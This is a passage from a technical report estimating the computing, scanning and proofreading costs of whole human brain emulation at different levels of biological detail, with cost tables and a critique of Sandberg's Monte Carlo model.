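The "minor" rating still looks reasonable for computing. A model might have 10^11 glial cells, each with 1,000 compartments and ten state variables per compartment. Updating every variable ten times a second, with ten operations per update, would require 10^17 FLOP/s and 1,000 TB of memory, at a cost of about $0.6 billion, mostly for memory. The research is much less advanced. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that most brain models still leave out neuromodulation, and that sensors for tracking neuromodulators in living animals cover only a small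 fraction of the hundreds known.

### What genes and proteins add

A strengthened synapse usually returns to its earlier state within hours unless the cell makes new proteins to maintain the change. *Molecular Constraints on Synaptic Tagging and Maintenance of Long-Term Potentiation* models one explanation for how the right synapses get those proteins. Strong activity leaves a temporary chemical tag on a synapse, and the dendrite makes a protein that produces a lasting change only at tagged synapses. The model uses only 23 differential equations, partly because a single variable represents all the proteins involved.

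In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that level 7 requires 10^26 FLOP/s, assuming that the computer recalculates 10^19 concentrations 10,000 times a second. They also note that gene expression, which changes over minutes to hours, does not need such a short time step.

A cheaper model would track the genes in each neuron as a whole and update them once a minute:

10^11 neurons × 20,000 genes × 10^3 operations ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s

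This is about three billion times less than 10^26, because updates are 600,000 times less frequent and there are 5,000 times fewer things to update.

The cheaper model leaves out three things that might matter. Dendrites make some proteins locally, close to the synapses that use them. Protein concentrations can differ from one part of a cell to another. And some proteins take part in fast signalling, which a one-minute time step would miss altogether. The next table adds these back in stages, keeping the roadmap's 1,000 operations and one byte per variable:

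| What the model tracks | State variables | Updates | FLOP/s | Memory (TB) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 genes in each neuron | 2 × 10^15 | Once a minute | 3 × 10^16 | 2,000 | $1.3 billion |
| 1,000 proteins at each synapse | 1.7 × 10^17 | Once a minute | 3 × 10^18 | 170,000 | $110 billion |
| 1,000 proteins in each compartment | 10^19 | Once a minute | 1.7 × 10^20 | 10 million | $6.4 trillion |
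| 1,000 proteins in each compartment | 10^19 | Once a second | 10^22 | 10 million | $14 trillion |
| 1,000 proteins in each compartment | 10^19 | 10,000 times a second | 10^26 | 10 million | $140,000 trillion |

A simulation that tracked 1,000 proteins in every compartment and updated them once a minute would need 27 times as many racks for memory as for arithmetic. Making the machine much cheaper would therefore mean tracking fewer proteins or fewer locations.

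The full 10^26 FLOP/s is necessary only if every protein, everywhere in the cell, can affect behaviour within a fraction of a millisecond, which is very unlikely. A more realistic design would run a fast cascade at each synapse and update the genes once a minute. The large cascade described earlier takes 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about 100,000 times as much as the gene updates. Most of the computation in such a level 7 model would therefore go to the fast chemistry at synapses, which level 6 already includes.

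A thousand proteins per compartment could still be too few. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that up to 35,000 types of protein take part directly in signalling. Each can exist in many forms. For example, a protein with ten sites for phosphate groups has 2^10, or 1,024, possible forms. If many of those forms behave differently, storing individual molecules may take less memory than storing the concentration of every form.

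### Noise from small numbers of molecules

Equations for concentrations work well when there are many molecules, because random events average out. A dendritic spine may hold too few for this. The number of molecules is

N = concentration × volume × 6.02 × 10^23

where concentration is in moles per litre and volume is in litres. *Modelling intracellular competition for calcium* uses a volume of 0.18 × 10^-15 litres for a single spine. At a concentration of one micromole per litre, the spine contains about 108 molecules of a substance, and at a tenth of that it contains 11.

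If molecules come and go independently, their number, N, typically varies by about √N, which is 10% of N for 108 molecules and 30% for 11. A space of 10^-12 litres, over 5,000 times larger, would hold 600,000 molecules at the higher concentration, and their number would vary by only 0.13%.

Noise matters most when the chemistry works like a switch. Some models store a memory in a set of reactions with two stable states, one for a weak synapse and one for a strong one. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations by Bhalla in which such switches became unstable in volumes below about 10^-15 litres. In a model based on continuous concentrations, the memory would be permanent, but a real spine might lose it by chance.

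Several methods include this noise without tracking the position of every molecule. The most exact method stores whole numbers of molecules and simulates reactions one at a time, choosing each reaction and its timing at random. *Modelling intracellular competition for calcium* uses this method for its single spine.

With more molecules, a program can keep the ordinary equations and add a random term. If one reaction makes p molecules per second and another removes q, their number changes over a short time Δt by (p − q)Δt, plus a random amount with a standard deviation of √((p + q)Δt). This works only if many reactions happen in each step and each reaction changes the total by a small fraction.

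A switch might need only one stored value, weak or strong, and a measured rate of flipping. If a synapse flips after 100 days on average, the chance that it flips within 30 days is

1 − e^(−30/100) ≈ 26%

The program can use this probability instead of simulating the chemistry. The emulation will then lose different synapses than the original brain does, but the original could have lost those synapses too. This satisfies the weaker test of emulation, which only requires errors to stay within the brain's own noise.

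The shortcut fails if the chance of flipping depends on something the model leaves out. For example, if a recent rise in calcium makes a flip more likely, the model has to track calcium and adjust the flip rate. Otherwise it may get the average number of flips right but change the wrong memories. The same applies to neurotransmitter release, which is also partly random.

### Why nobody can simulate a neuron atom by atom

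Molecular dynamics is the most detailed method in common use. It calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance and repeats. Zanichelli and colleagues report that typical simulations cover picoseconds to nanoseconds (10^-12 to 10^-9 seconds), and that powerful hardware extends this to a few microseconds. Ion channels, however, often take milliseconds or longer to open or close.

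The roadmap estimates that level 10 would need 10^43 FLOP/s, even though it counts molecules rather than atoms. Divided among 10^11 neurons, that is 10^32 FLOP/s per neuron. At its Linpack speed, LineShine would take about 1,400 years to simulate one millisecond of a single neuron's activity and 1.4 million years to simulate one second.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect molecular dynamics to help indirectly. Researchers can simulate one ion channel, calculate how quickly it opens and use that rate in a compartmental model. This adds to the cost of research rather than the cost of running the emulation, because a rate calculated for one type of channel applies to every copy of it.

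Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to need more detail than later ones, because their builders will not yet know what they can safely leave out. Two participants at the 2007 workshop thought that early versions might need elements of levels 8 and 9, but that mature ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5.

### How long the emulation has to run

Zanichelli and colleagues grade a model's learning by whether it covers seconds, days or years. A model that runs for a few seconds may need only fixed synaptic strengths and short-term adaptation. A model that runs for minutes or hours also needs a rule for lasting changes in synaptic strength, and probably neuromodulators and slow signals from glia.

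Gene expression can change during a run of several days, but the modeller may still hold it fixed. The learning rule could assume that a cell always makes the proteins needed to preserve a strong synaptic change. Genes also drive the daily cycle of sleep and waking, but the program could use a 24-hour signal instead. The emulation would then respond normally to most events, as long as the brain's gene expression at the time of scanning was a reasonable guide to the next few days.

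Over years, small errors in such a rule add up. If it wrongly lost 1% of lasting memories each day, the emulation would still have 97% of them after three days, but less than 3% after a year. Gene expression also regulates how readily synapses change, so a cell that could not adjust this might become steadily worse at learning.

The brain's physical structure also changes. Sandberg and Bostrom report that some spines appear or disappear within hours to days, though most last for months, and that dendrites grow and retract over months. They expect simulating these changes to take little computing compared with simulating neural activity, but the model would need rules for where new branches and synapses form.

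Adding gene expression to a long emulation run could therefore cost as little as $1.3 billion in hardware if one update per neuron per minute is enough. Finding out whether that rate is enough may cost more. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even changes lasting hours to days are difficult to study, because researchers cannot easily follow complex molecular reactions in living tissue for that long. Testing a rule meant to hold for years would require much longer experiments, and a real-time emulation would have to run just as long to produce comparable results.

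## What each level requires of the brain scan

The largest simulations so far use invented or averaged wiring, but an emulation of a particular brain needs that brain's own wiring. Every method that can map a whole brain synapse by synapse works only on dead tissue. Technicians pump chemicals through the brain to preserve its structure, then remove the brain, stain it, cut it up and image the pieces. The emulation's builders have to infer whatever the images leave out, or do without it.

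### The size of a wiring scan

The product of such a scan is a connectome, a complete map of which neurons connect to which through which synapses. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres (nm) wide, and synapses are 200 to 800 nm across. To follow the axons and recognise the synapses, researchers usually ask for voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nm wide, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Many electron microscope scans use voxels that are longer in depth than they are wide, because the microscope resolves finer detail across a slice than a knife can cut in depth. With voxels of 5 × 5 × 50 nm and a brain of 1.4 litres, the count is

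1.4 × 10^-3 m³ ÷ (1.25 × 10^-24 m³) ≈ 1.1 × 10^21 voxels

At one byte per voxel, that is 1.1 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes, or a thousand exabytes). Other voxel sizes give rather different totals. The table's 18 nm row and its disk price of $11 per terabyte come from *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024). The 10 nm and 25 nm rows come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

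| Voxel size (nm) | Bytes per voxel | Mouse brain (exabytes) | Human brain (exabytes) | Disks for the human scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 × 50 | 1 | 0.4 | 1,100 | $12 billion |
| 10 × 10 × 10 | 2 | 1 | 2,000 to 2,800 | $22 billion to $31 billion |
| 18 × 18 × 18 | 1 | 0.086 | 206 | $2.3 billion |
| 25 × 25 × 25 | 2 | 0.064 | 128 to 180 | $1.4 billion to $2 billion |

Zanichelli and colleagues put the world's digital storage in 2025 at around 16 zettabytes, and the largest of these totals would fill over a sixth of it. Even a mouse scan at 10 nm would be about 70 times the size of all the data archives of the BRAIN Initiative, a US research programme. Those archives hold nearly 14 petabytes, according to NIMH's *BRAIN Initiative*.

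Compression could remove most of the storage cost. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a method that shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times without harming later tracing. At that maximum, 2,800 exabytes would shrink to 22, and the disks would cost $240 million. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect early projects to keep enough raw data to show the small structures inside cells, since nobody yet knows which of them an emulation needs. Not knowing the required level of detail therefore adds to the storage cost, even if the final model turns out to be simple.

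### What electron microscopes show and miss

An electron microscope fires a beam of electrons at tissue stained with heavy metals, which stick to membranes and proteins. In one design, the beam passes through slices 30 to 100 nm thick. In another, the microscope images the surface of a block of tissue. A blade or an ion beam then shaves off a thin layer, and the process repeats.

A team in Britain, the United States and Portugal used the second approach to map the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that they cut the tissue into 66 pieces and ran seven microscopes for a year. The map has 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections. No complete map exists for any mammal.

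The images show the outline of every cell and the position and size of every synapse. From them, a modeller can work out which neurons connect and how long each axon is, and therefore how long its spikes take to arrive. The images also show the length, thickness and branching of each dendrite, which a compartmental model needs. Compartments are tens of micrometres long, thousands of times the width of a voxel, so a scan that resolves the wiring has more than enough detail for them. Moving from level 4 to level 5 therefore adds nothing to this part of the scan, although it multiplies the computing demand by at least a hundred.

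The images reveal little about molecules, including neurotransmitters, receptor types, ion channels and the proteins that distinguish one class of neuron from another. This is a problem even at level 4, where the model must specify whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target. At level 5, the equation for each compartment also requires the maximum conductance of each type of channel in its membrane, which the images don't provide. Gap junctions, through which current passes directly from cell to cell, are also hard to find because they are only about 2 nm wide.

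### Expansion microscopy, step by step

A light microscope can show molecules, because antibodies that carry coloured dyes will stick to chosen proteins. Its weakness is resolution, which is about 250 nm across the image and 550 nm in depth. Expansion microscopy gets around this by making the tissue bigger. One method, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, enlarges mouse brain tissue about 24-fold in each direction over four to five days:

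1. Fix the brain and cut it into slices 50 to 70 micrometres thick.
2. Soak a slice in chemicals that form a swellable gel throughout the tissue.
3. Denature the proteins, which loosens the tissue so that it can stretch evenly.
4. Add water, so that the gel swells and pulls the tissue apart in all directions.
5. Set the swollen slice in a second gel that holds its shape, then in a third that swells again.
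6. Stain all the protein with one dye, to show the outlines of the cells, and add antibodies for the proteins of interest.
7. Image the slice under a light microscope.

To label more proteins than the microscope has colours, a laboratory washes out the first antibodies, adds another set and images the tissue again. A computer then lines up the rounds. If every round takes equally long,

imaging time = rounds × time per round

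rounds = (1 + labels) ÷ colours per round, rounded up

The stain that shows cell outlines takes up one colour. With three colours per round, the first two labels fit in the same round as that stain, 20 labels need seven rounds in all, and 100 need 34. The amount of data grows in proportion to the number of colours.

Three recent demonstrations show how far this approach has progressed. Tavakoli and colleagues expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and densely traced neurons in a volume of roughly a million cubic micrometres, which took 6.5 hours to image. They also labelled several synaptic proteins in the same tissue, and used a label for a gap-junction protein in astrocytes to show electrical connections. Kang and colleagues imaged more than 20 proteins in one specimen over successive rounds, and aligned the rounds to within about 25 to 39 nm. PRISM, a method from the non-profit E11 Bio, uses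 labels to help with tracing. Viruses carry genes for 18 marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own random combination, which a computer can use as a barcode to match two pieces of one neuron across a gap. PRISM improved automatic tracing eightfold over single-colour methods in mouse hippocampus.

A barcode of 18 proteins, each either present or absent, has 2^18, or about 262,000, possible combinations, so roughly 270 neurons in a mouse brain would share each one and would have to be told apart by position. The best intravenous virus that Zanichelli and colleagues mention reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so anyone who wanted their brain scanned this way would need gene therapy before death.

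Size is another obstacle. Enlarging tissue 24-fold in each direction multiplies its volume by 13,824, and Collins and colleagues calculate that an expanded human brain would be over 3.5 metres long. It would have to be in pieces, but they found no established way to cut tissue cleanly before or after expansion. *Whole Mouse Brain Delipidation, Immunolabeling, and Expansion Microscopy* (Javeri, Ouellette and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol for labelling and expanding a mouse brain in one piece. But imaging of whole expanded brains has so far been coarse. The Allen Institute's ExA-SPIM microscope images a mouse brain expanded threefold in about 24 hours per colour, at a resolution far too low to trace every neuron.

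### Which levels each method can serve

| Method | What it reads | Levels it can serve | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray imaging at 300 nm | Positions of cells, routes of long fibres | 2 and 3 | Project under way for a human brain |
| Electron microscopy | All cell outlines and synapses | 4, and the geometry for 5 | Whole fly brain, about 1 cubic millimetre of mouse and of human cortex |
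| Expansion with a general protein stain | Much the same | 4, and the geometry for 5 | About 0.001 cubic millimetres |
| Expansion with antibody labels | Some 20 chosen proteins | Receptors and channels for 4 and 5, a small part of 6 and 7 | Small pieces of mouse brain |
| RNA sequencing in place | Which genes a cell is using | Cell types for 4 and 5, part of 7 | Millions of cells in the mouse forebrain |

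X-ray imaging is fast because X-rays penetrate thick tissue. SYNAPSE, an Asian-Pacific collaboration, has reached one cubic millimetre per minute. At that rate, a human brain would take about 2.3 years of continuous imaging. SYNAPSE's images cannot resolve synapses, though other groups have resolved them with X-rays in small samples.

No current method can read the full synaptic state that level 6 requires across a whole brain. The detergent and repeated washing in an expansion protocol would remove most dissolved small molecules. Losing calcium and other short-lived signals may not matter, because a model can reset them when it starts. The lasting chemical state is a bigger problem, because an antibody that binds a protein at one phosphorylated site does not show the state of the protein's other sites.

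At level 7, the roadmap's compute estimate assumes a thousand proteins and small molecules per compartment, about 50 times as many as laboratories have labelled in a single specimen. RNA sequencing covers far more genes, but it mostly shows which proteins a cell is preparing to make, not where they end up. At level 8, denaturing the tissue would break up many of the protein assemblies that the scan has to record. A scan fine enough to locate individual proteins, at perhaps 1 nm per voxel, would take up 1.4 × 10^24 bytes, almost 90 times the world's storage in 2025.

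### The price of a wiring scan

Most cost estimates are for a mouse brain, and they trace back to a 2023 study for the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. According to Schons, the study estimated $200 million to $300 million for imaging with 20 electron microscopes over five years, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, which means correcting errors in automatically traced neurons.

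Proofreading costs so much because a small mistake can detach or misdirect a whole branch. A millimetre of axon imaged at 20 nm crosses 50,000 images. If an algorithm breaks the axon in one image or joins it to a neighbour, it assigns every synapse beyond that point to the wrong cell. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading a mouse brain by hand would take around 100,000 person-years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is just under three hours for each of the brain's 70 million neurons. Large neurons take far longer. Zanichelli and colleagues give 40 hours for the local axon branches of one pyramidal neuron in the mouse cortex, or $400 at an outsourced wage of $10 an hour.

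Wages explain much of the disagreement about the total. At $10 an hour, 100,000 person-years cost $2 billion. A total of $7 billion to $21 billion works out to $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same study for a proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion", and Asimov Press's *Barcoding Brains* puts the whole project at $10 billion over 15 years.

E11 Bio (2024) also adapted the Wellcome figures, but included automated image alignment and neuron tracing, which the shorter summaries omit. This stage costs $400 million a year for two years and brings the total to between $8.1 billion and $22.1 billion. E11 Bio attributes more than 95% of the cost to proofreading, but by these figures proofreading accounts for between 86% and 95%.

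#### PATHFINDER

Google Research's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, is the main reason recent estimates are lower. It first generates many possible ways of joining fragments into neurons. A second model, trained on thousands of human-checked reconstructions, then uses a larger region to score how plausible each result's shape is for a neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report an 84-fold gain in proofreading throughput, but add that the result comes from a preprint, used high-quality images, and still needs validation on other data.

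Dividing $7 billion to $21 billion by 84 gives $83 million to $250 million. Schons puts PATHFINDER's rate at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, which allows another check. If that means an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or $74 million at $10 an hour.

Automatic tracing, at $800 million, would then be the largest item in E11 Bio's version of the budget, and the total would be about $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion. Reducing the total much further would require savings at every stage. E11 Bio claims that PRISM can cut imaging costs by a factor of 10 and tracing costs by a factor of 10 to 100. If those savings could be combined with PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain in proofreading, the total would fall to between $120 million and $360 million. However, E11 Bio is describing its own product, and PATHFINDER's result comes from electron microscopy,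 not expanded tissue.

#### The newest estimates

Schons's 2026 essay gives figures in that range. He describes a path to the mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, but later puts the first one in the low hundreds of millions and further ones in the tens of millions. For a human brain he multiplies by 1,000, which gives about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each one after it. These estimates use current prices for microscopes and storage, and he assumes that proofreading will soon be almost entirely automatic.

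The factor of 1,000 is close to the ratio of human to mouse neurons, but imaging and storage costs depend on volume, and the human brain has 2,400 times the volume of the mouse brain. The next table shows several mouse estimates multiplied by 2,400. One of them is scaled up from the $33 million budget of a Harvard-led project to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus.

| Basis of the estimate | Mouse | Human, scaled by volume |
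|---|---|---|
| Wellcome's figures, as adapted by E11 Bio | $8.1 billion to $22.1 billion | $19 trillion to $53 trillion |
| Hippocampus project, scaled up | $1.7 billion | $4 trillion |
| Schons, 2026 | $100 million | $240 billion |

These estimates vary by a factor of more than 100, even though they are all for a wiring map with the same biological detail. They vary because they differ in how much of the work people still have to do. At PATHFINDER's reported rate, proofreading a human brain would take 18 billion hours and cost $180 billion at $10 an hour, more than Schons allows for the entire first map. His human estimate therefore depends on a further improvement in automation that nobody has yet demonstrated.

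Electron microscopes have become cheaper to use. Collins and colleagues describe a design that costs about $500,000 per microscope. Four of them, running 65% of the time, could image a cubic millimetre in a projected 37 days. At that rate, about 40 microscopes could image a mouse brain in five years for $20 million, not including maintenance, tissue preparation and staff. A human brain would need 97,000 microscopes, at a cost of $49 billion.

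### What molecular labels add

Nobody has priced a molecularly labelled scan of a whole human brain in any detail, but the data that Collins and colleagues collected on light microscopes allow a rough estimate. One of the designs they compare costs $104,000. Combined with 24-fold expansion, it would need 155 years to image a mouse brain once and 373,000 years for a human brain. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

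- A microscope lasts five years, and maintaining it costs as much as buying it, which is about the ratio Zanichelli and colleagues give for electron microscopes.
- It records three colours at once, always at full resolution.
- Antibodies, cutting, labour and failed rounds cost nothing.

A single round then costs $6.4 million for a mouse and $15.5 billion for a human:

| Labels | Extra rounds | Added cost, mouse | Added cost, human |
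|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 20 | 6 | $39 million | $93 billion |
| 100 | 33 | $210 million | $510 billion |
| 1,000 | 333 | $2.1 billion | $5.2 trillion |

On this estimate, 20 labels would roughly double Schons's price for a human connectome, and 100 labels would multiply it by six. The mouse figures are consistent with the budget tiers in Zanichelli and colleagues' web summary, which start at $100 million for a first mouse connectome and $1 billion for comprehensive mouse datasets that combine several kinds of measurement.

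The true costs could be much higher or lower. The microscope speeds are real, but nobody has used these microscopes on tissue expanded 24-fold, and antibodies for a whole human brain could be a large expense. Costs could be lower because proteins at a synapse may not need the resolution that thin axons do. Imaging the labels with 50 nm voxels instead of 18 nm ones would cut the number of voxels by a factor of 21. A faster microscope in the same comparison would cost about a tenth as much per round, but it dissolves each layer of tissue after imaging it, so the tissue can't be stained again.

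The last two rows also assume that tissue would survive 34 or 334 rounds of washing and staining, and that the images from every round would still align. Laboratories have achieved roughly twenty labels in small specimens, and the cost estimates for more labels than that assume a method that does not yet exist.

### Inferring function from structure

Inferring function from structure in an ordinary wiring scan would avoid most of these costs, and Tavakoli and colleagues have demonstrated a simple form of this. They trained a neural network on tissue that had both the general stain and labels for synaptic proteins. The network then predicted the positions of the labels from the general stain alone, with high accuracy on tissue not used in training. A project could label a small sample of a brain and infer the positions of the same proteins everywhere else.

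Those labels mark each synapse's location and type, but its strength is harder to predict. Size is a useful guide because a larger excitatory synapse generally has room for more AMPA receptors, and so produces a larger response. The predictions don't have to be exact. If each estimate is independently off by a random 50%, the total input from 100 equally strong synapses is off by only 5%, because the relative error in the total shrinks with the square root of the number of synapses.

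Silent synapses break this rule because electron micrographs don't show that they lack AMPA receptors, and the resulting errors all run in one direction. No amount of training data will help a network tell silent synapses from active ones if they look identical in the scan. If a fifth of a neuron's synapses were silent and the model treated them as active, the neuron would receive 25% too much input. Reducing every synapse's strength by a fifth would correct the total, but the neuron would still respond to the wrong combinations of inputs. Learning can make silent synapses active, so the pattern of silent and active ones may be part of a memory.

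A label for AMPA receptors would solve the problem directly. In expanded tissue, it could share a round with the general stain and use one of the two spare colours. An electron microscope scan has no spare colours, and molecular labelling is hard to fit into the process. Measuring the same property of a synapse could therefore cost almost nothing extra in expanded tissue but be infeasible with an electron microscope.

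Gene expression offers a similar shortcut for ion channels. Laboratories can record a neuron's electrical activity, draw out its contents and sequence its RNA. Neurons that use similar genes tend to fire in similar ways, so a scan might need only enough information to assign each neuron a type. The model could then look up the channels for that type. With 10,000 types, two bytes would be enough to store each neuron's type, or 172 gigabytes for a human brain. But neurons of one type are not identical, and RNA gives little information about where along a dendrite the channels sit. These limitations may be acceptable at level 4, where the whole neuron has one voltage, but less so at level 5, where the model is meant to reproduce what happens in individual branches.

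How well any of this works is still unclear. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge, and want experiments that measure receptors, synapse size and electrical responses in the same neurons. Schons calls the approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored", and expects that studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data a mammalian project needs. Measuring 100 labels across one human brain would cost thousands of times more than those studies, and their results would apply to every later scan. The research is therefore worth funding even if it is unlikely to succeed.

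### How scan cost rises with level of detail

The computing estimates rise at every level of detail. Scanning costs stay flat as long as one method can capture the data the model requires, then jump when a level requires data that method can't capture. The table compares the two, using the computing totals printed in the roadmap.

| Level | FLOP/s | What the scan has to add | Added scanning cost for a human brain |
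|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^18 | Wiring, synapse size, excitation or inhibition | $100 billion to $240 billion, with near-complete automation |
| 5 | 10^22 | Channel types and positions | Little if cell type predicts them, about $93 billion for 20 labels |
| 6 | 10^25 | Lasting chemical state of each synapse | $510 billion for 100 labels, if tissue survives the rounds |
| 7 | 10^26 | Amounts of about 1,000 proteins in each place | $5.2 trillion, if tissue survives the rounds |
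| 8 to 10 | 10^27 to 10^43 | Protein assemblies, then single molecules | No method to price |

Between levels 4 and 5, the published estimate of computing demand grows 10,000-fold, while the price of the scan at most roughly doubles. Between levels 7 and 8, the scan becomes the bigger obstacle. Level 8 would need a computer ten times larger than level 7 would, which is a matter of money and time, but it would also need a scanning instrument that nobody has invented.

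The jumps in scanning requirements between levels also depend on which details must be measured in the individual brain. If protein amounts could be predicted from each neuron's type and recent activity, a level 7 model would need no more scanning than a level 5 model. Conversely, if silent synapses held much of a person's memory, the scan for a level 4 model would need molecular labels.

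## How much of the cost uncertainty comes from level of detail

Whether level of detail is the main source of uncertainty depends on which cost is being estimated, the cost of computing alone or of the whole programme, and on how many levels are still plausible.

### What experts have said about the required level

The usual range, levels 4 to 6, comes from an informal poll of workshop participants in 2007. Two participants were more optimistic about less detailed models, and two thought that parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. These four are a sizeable minority, since Sandberg and Bostrom thank only 13 workshop participants by name.

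Participants also disagreed about the minimum level of detail needed to emulate a particular person. John Fiala put it at level 4, but thought that fully capturing the effects of ion channels, signalling molecules and random synaptic release would probably take level 6 or deeper. Others thought emulating a particular person needed at least level 5.

The minimum has changed little since then. The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025's *Research Report* (2025), a web version of the 2025 review, defines a "minimal brain emulation" as one with at least point neurons, an accurate map of synapses and a diversity of cell types, which corresponds to level 4. A model must meet this definition to count as an emulation at all, but level 4 may not be enough for a faithful one.

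The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a later meeting of about thirty researchers, whose talks emphasized different levels of biological detail. Michael Andregg, who works on computing hardware, thought that building the model might be easier than people assume if a circuit-level simulation is enough. Renaud Jolivet argued that earlier speakers had overlooked glia, for which computational models are lacking. Barry Bentley stressed signals that bypass synapses. He reported that in *C. elegans*, synapses directly connect only about 1% of neuron pairs with correlated activity. This is only limited evidence for such signals, because two neurons can also be correlated through a chain of synapses or a shared input.

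On the earlier estimates, simple models of glia and of drifting chemicals would together add only about $1 billion to the computing bill.

The widest disagreement about cost at the meeting was unrelated to the level of detail. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome said that a project could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for under $100 million. The lowest estimate in the previous section is a thousand times higher.

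### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to combine these uncertainties. A Monte Carlo model draws each unknown quantity at random, works out the result and repeats the process many times. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, each with the following steps:

1. Draw the required level of detail from a distribution centred on detailed electrophysiology, roughly level 5, with a spread of one level.
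2. Look up the computing demand for that level.
3. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with every factor of ten equally likely.
4. Draw a forecast of computing power per dollar, by fitting a curve to a random resample of historical data. The hardware is ready when the budget can buy enough of it.
5. Draw a starting date for serious research within the next 30 years. Add about 10 years for scanning, with a standard deviation of 10, and a separate delay for neuroscience, with a standard deviation of 30.
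6. Take the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates.

He used an S-shaped curve for computing power, which flattens as it nears physical limits, and tried two historical datasets. He also tried a plain exponential. The dates below exclude scenarios in which the hardware never becomes good enough.

| Hardware forecast | Median arrival | Middle half of scenarios | Last to arrive: hardware, scanning, neuroscience | Never arrives |
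|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee data | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 56%, 8%, 35% | 20% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 32%, 17%, 51% | 51% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | Mostly hardware | None |

Level of detail dominates the first half of this calculation. Around level 5, one level is worth three or four factors of ten in computing, so its standard deviation is about 3.5 factors of ten. The budget's is 3/√12, or 0.87. The variances of independent quantities add:

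3.5² + 0.87² ≈ 12.25 + 0.75 = 13

Level of detail therefore accounts for about 94% of the variance in how much computing each dollar must buy.

The level of detail matters less for the arrival date. If hardware improves tenfold every 6.4 years, as in the roadmap's commodity trend, a change of one level shifts the hardware date by about 22 years. The neuroscience delay has a standard deviation of 30 years, and switching from the S-curve to the exponential shifts the median by 51 years. By 2100, the 90% range for computing power per dollar on the Koh and Magee data spans 37 orders of magnitude, more than the gap between levels 3 and 10.

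The hardware results may also contain a unit error. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), "roughly proteome level simulations". That equals 10^33 instructions per second, whereas the roadmap gives 10^26 FLOP/s for the proteome level.

The exponential dates suggest that the error could be in the program as well as the text. With the median budget of about $30 million, the commodity trend reaches level 5 in about 2059. For the date to be 2115 instead, tenfold gains would have to come only every 13 years, half the trend's rate. If the program required a million times too much computing, tenfold gains every 7.6 years would produce the same date. Correcting such an error would make the exponential hardware dates about 45 years earlier and leave neuroscience as the last obstacle in many more scenarios.

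Two simplifications matter more for a cost estimate. Sandberg put no price on scanning, and he sampled the scanning and neuroscience delays independently of the level of detail, so in his model a level 7 brain takes no longer to scan or understand than a level 4 one. He also left out memory because he expected it to be affordable long before processing, but memory determines how large a machine a point-neuron emulation needs on 2026 hardware. He called the model "merely a convolution" of his own guesses. It is useful for seeing how those guesses interact, but it doesn't test them.

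### Ranking the sources of uncertainty

The estimates from earlier sections allow a comparison in dollars. The starting point is a human emulation with 300 compartments per neuron, running in real time at peak speed on 2026 hardware:

- Computing: $44 billion
- Microscopes for a wiring scan: $49 billion
- Proofreading at PATHFINDER's reported rate: $180 billion

The total is $273 billion. Each row of the next table varies one item and holds the others fixed. The last two columns give the ratio between the highest and lowest costs in the range as a power of ten, so a 3 means the highest is a thousand times the lowest. Every version of the computer costs at least about $1 billion because it has to store the synapses.

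| What varies | Range | Computing bill | Whole programme bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail, using the roadmap's totals | Level 4 to level 6 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Level of detail, using the recalculated costs | Point neurons to a large chemical cascade at every synapse | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| The same, with slower chemistry | Cascade updated every 10 milliseconds instead of every 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Compartments per neuron | 2 to 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
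| Share of peak speed that the program reaches | 100% to 2% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Running speed | Real time to 1,000 times slower | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Hardware price in ten years | Performance per dollar grows by 36% to 66% a year | 0.9 | Under 0.1 |
| Proofreading | $180 billion to $50 trillion | None | 2.3 |
| Imaging | $49 billion to $720 billion | None | 0.5 |
| Molecular labels | 0 to 100 | None | 0.5 |

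The claim that level of detail is the main driver of uncertainty is well supported for computing cost. The number of compartments is a choice of detail within level 5, so the largest entries in the computing column are matters of detail. Hardware price adds less than a factor of ten over a decade. Running speed matters more than hardware price, but it is chosen rather than unknown.

The largest source of uncertainty in the cost of the whole programme depends on which estimates are used. With the roadmap's totals, it is still level of detail by a wide margin, because a level 6 computer would cost $14,000 trillion, far more than any scan. With the recalculated costs, it is proofreading. If the chemistry can run on a 10-millisecond time step, the choice between point neurons and full synaptic chemistry changes the total by only about 40%.

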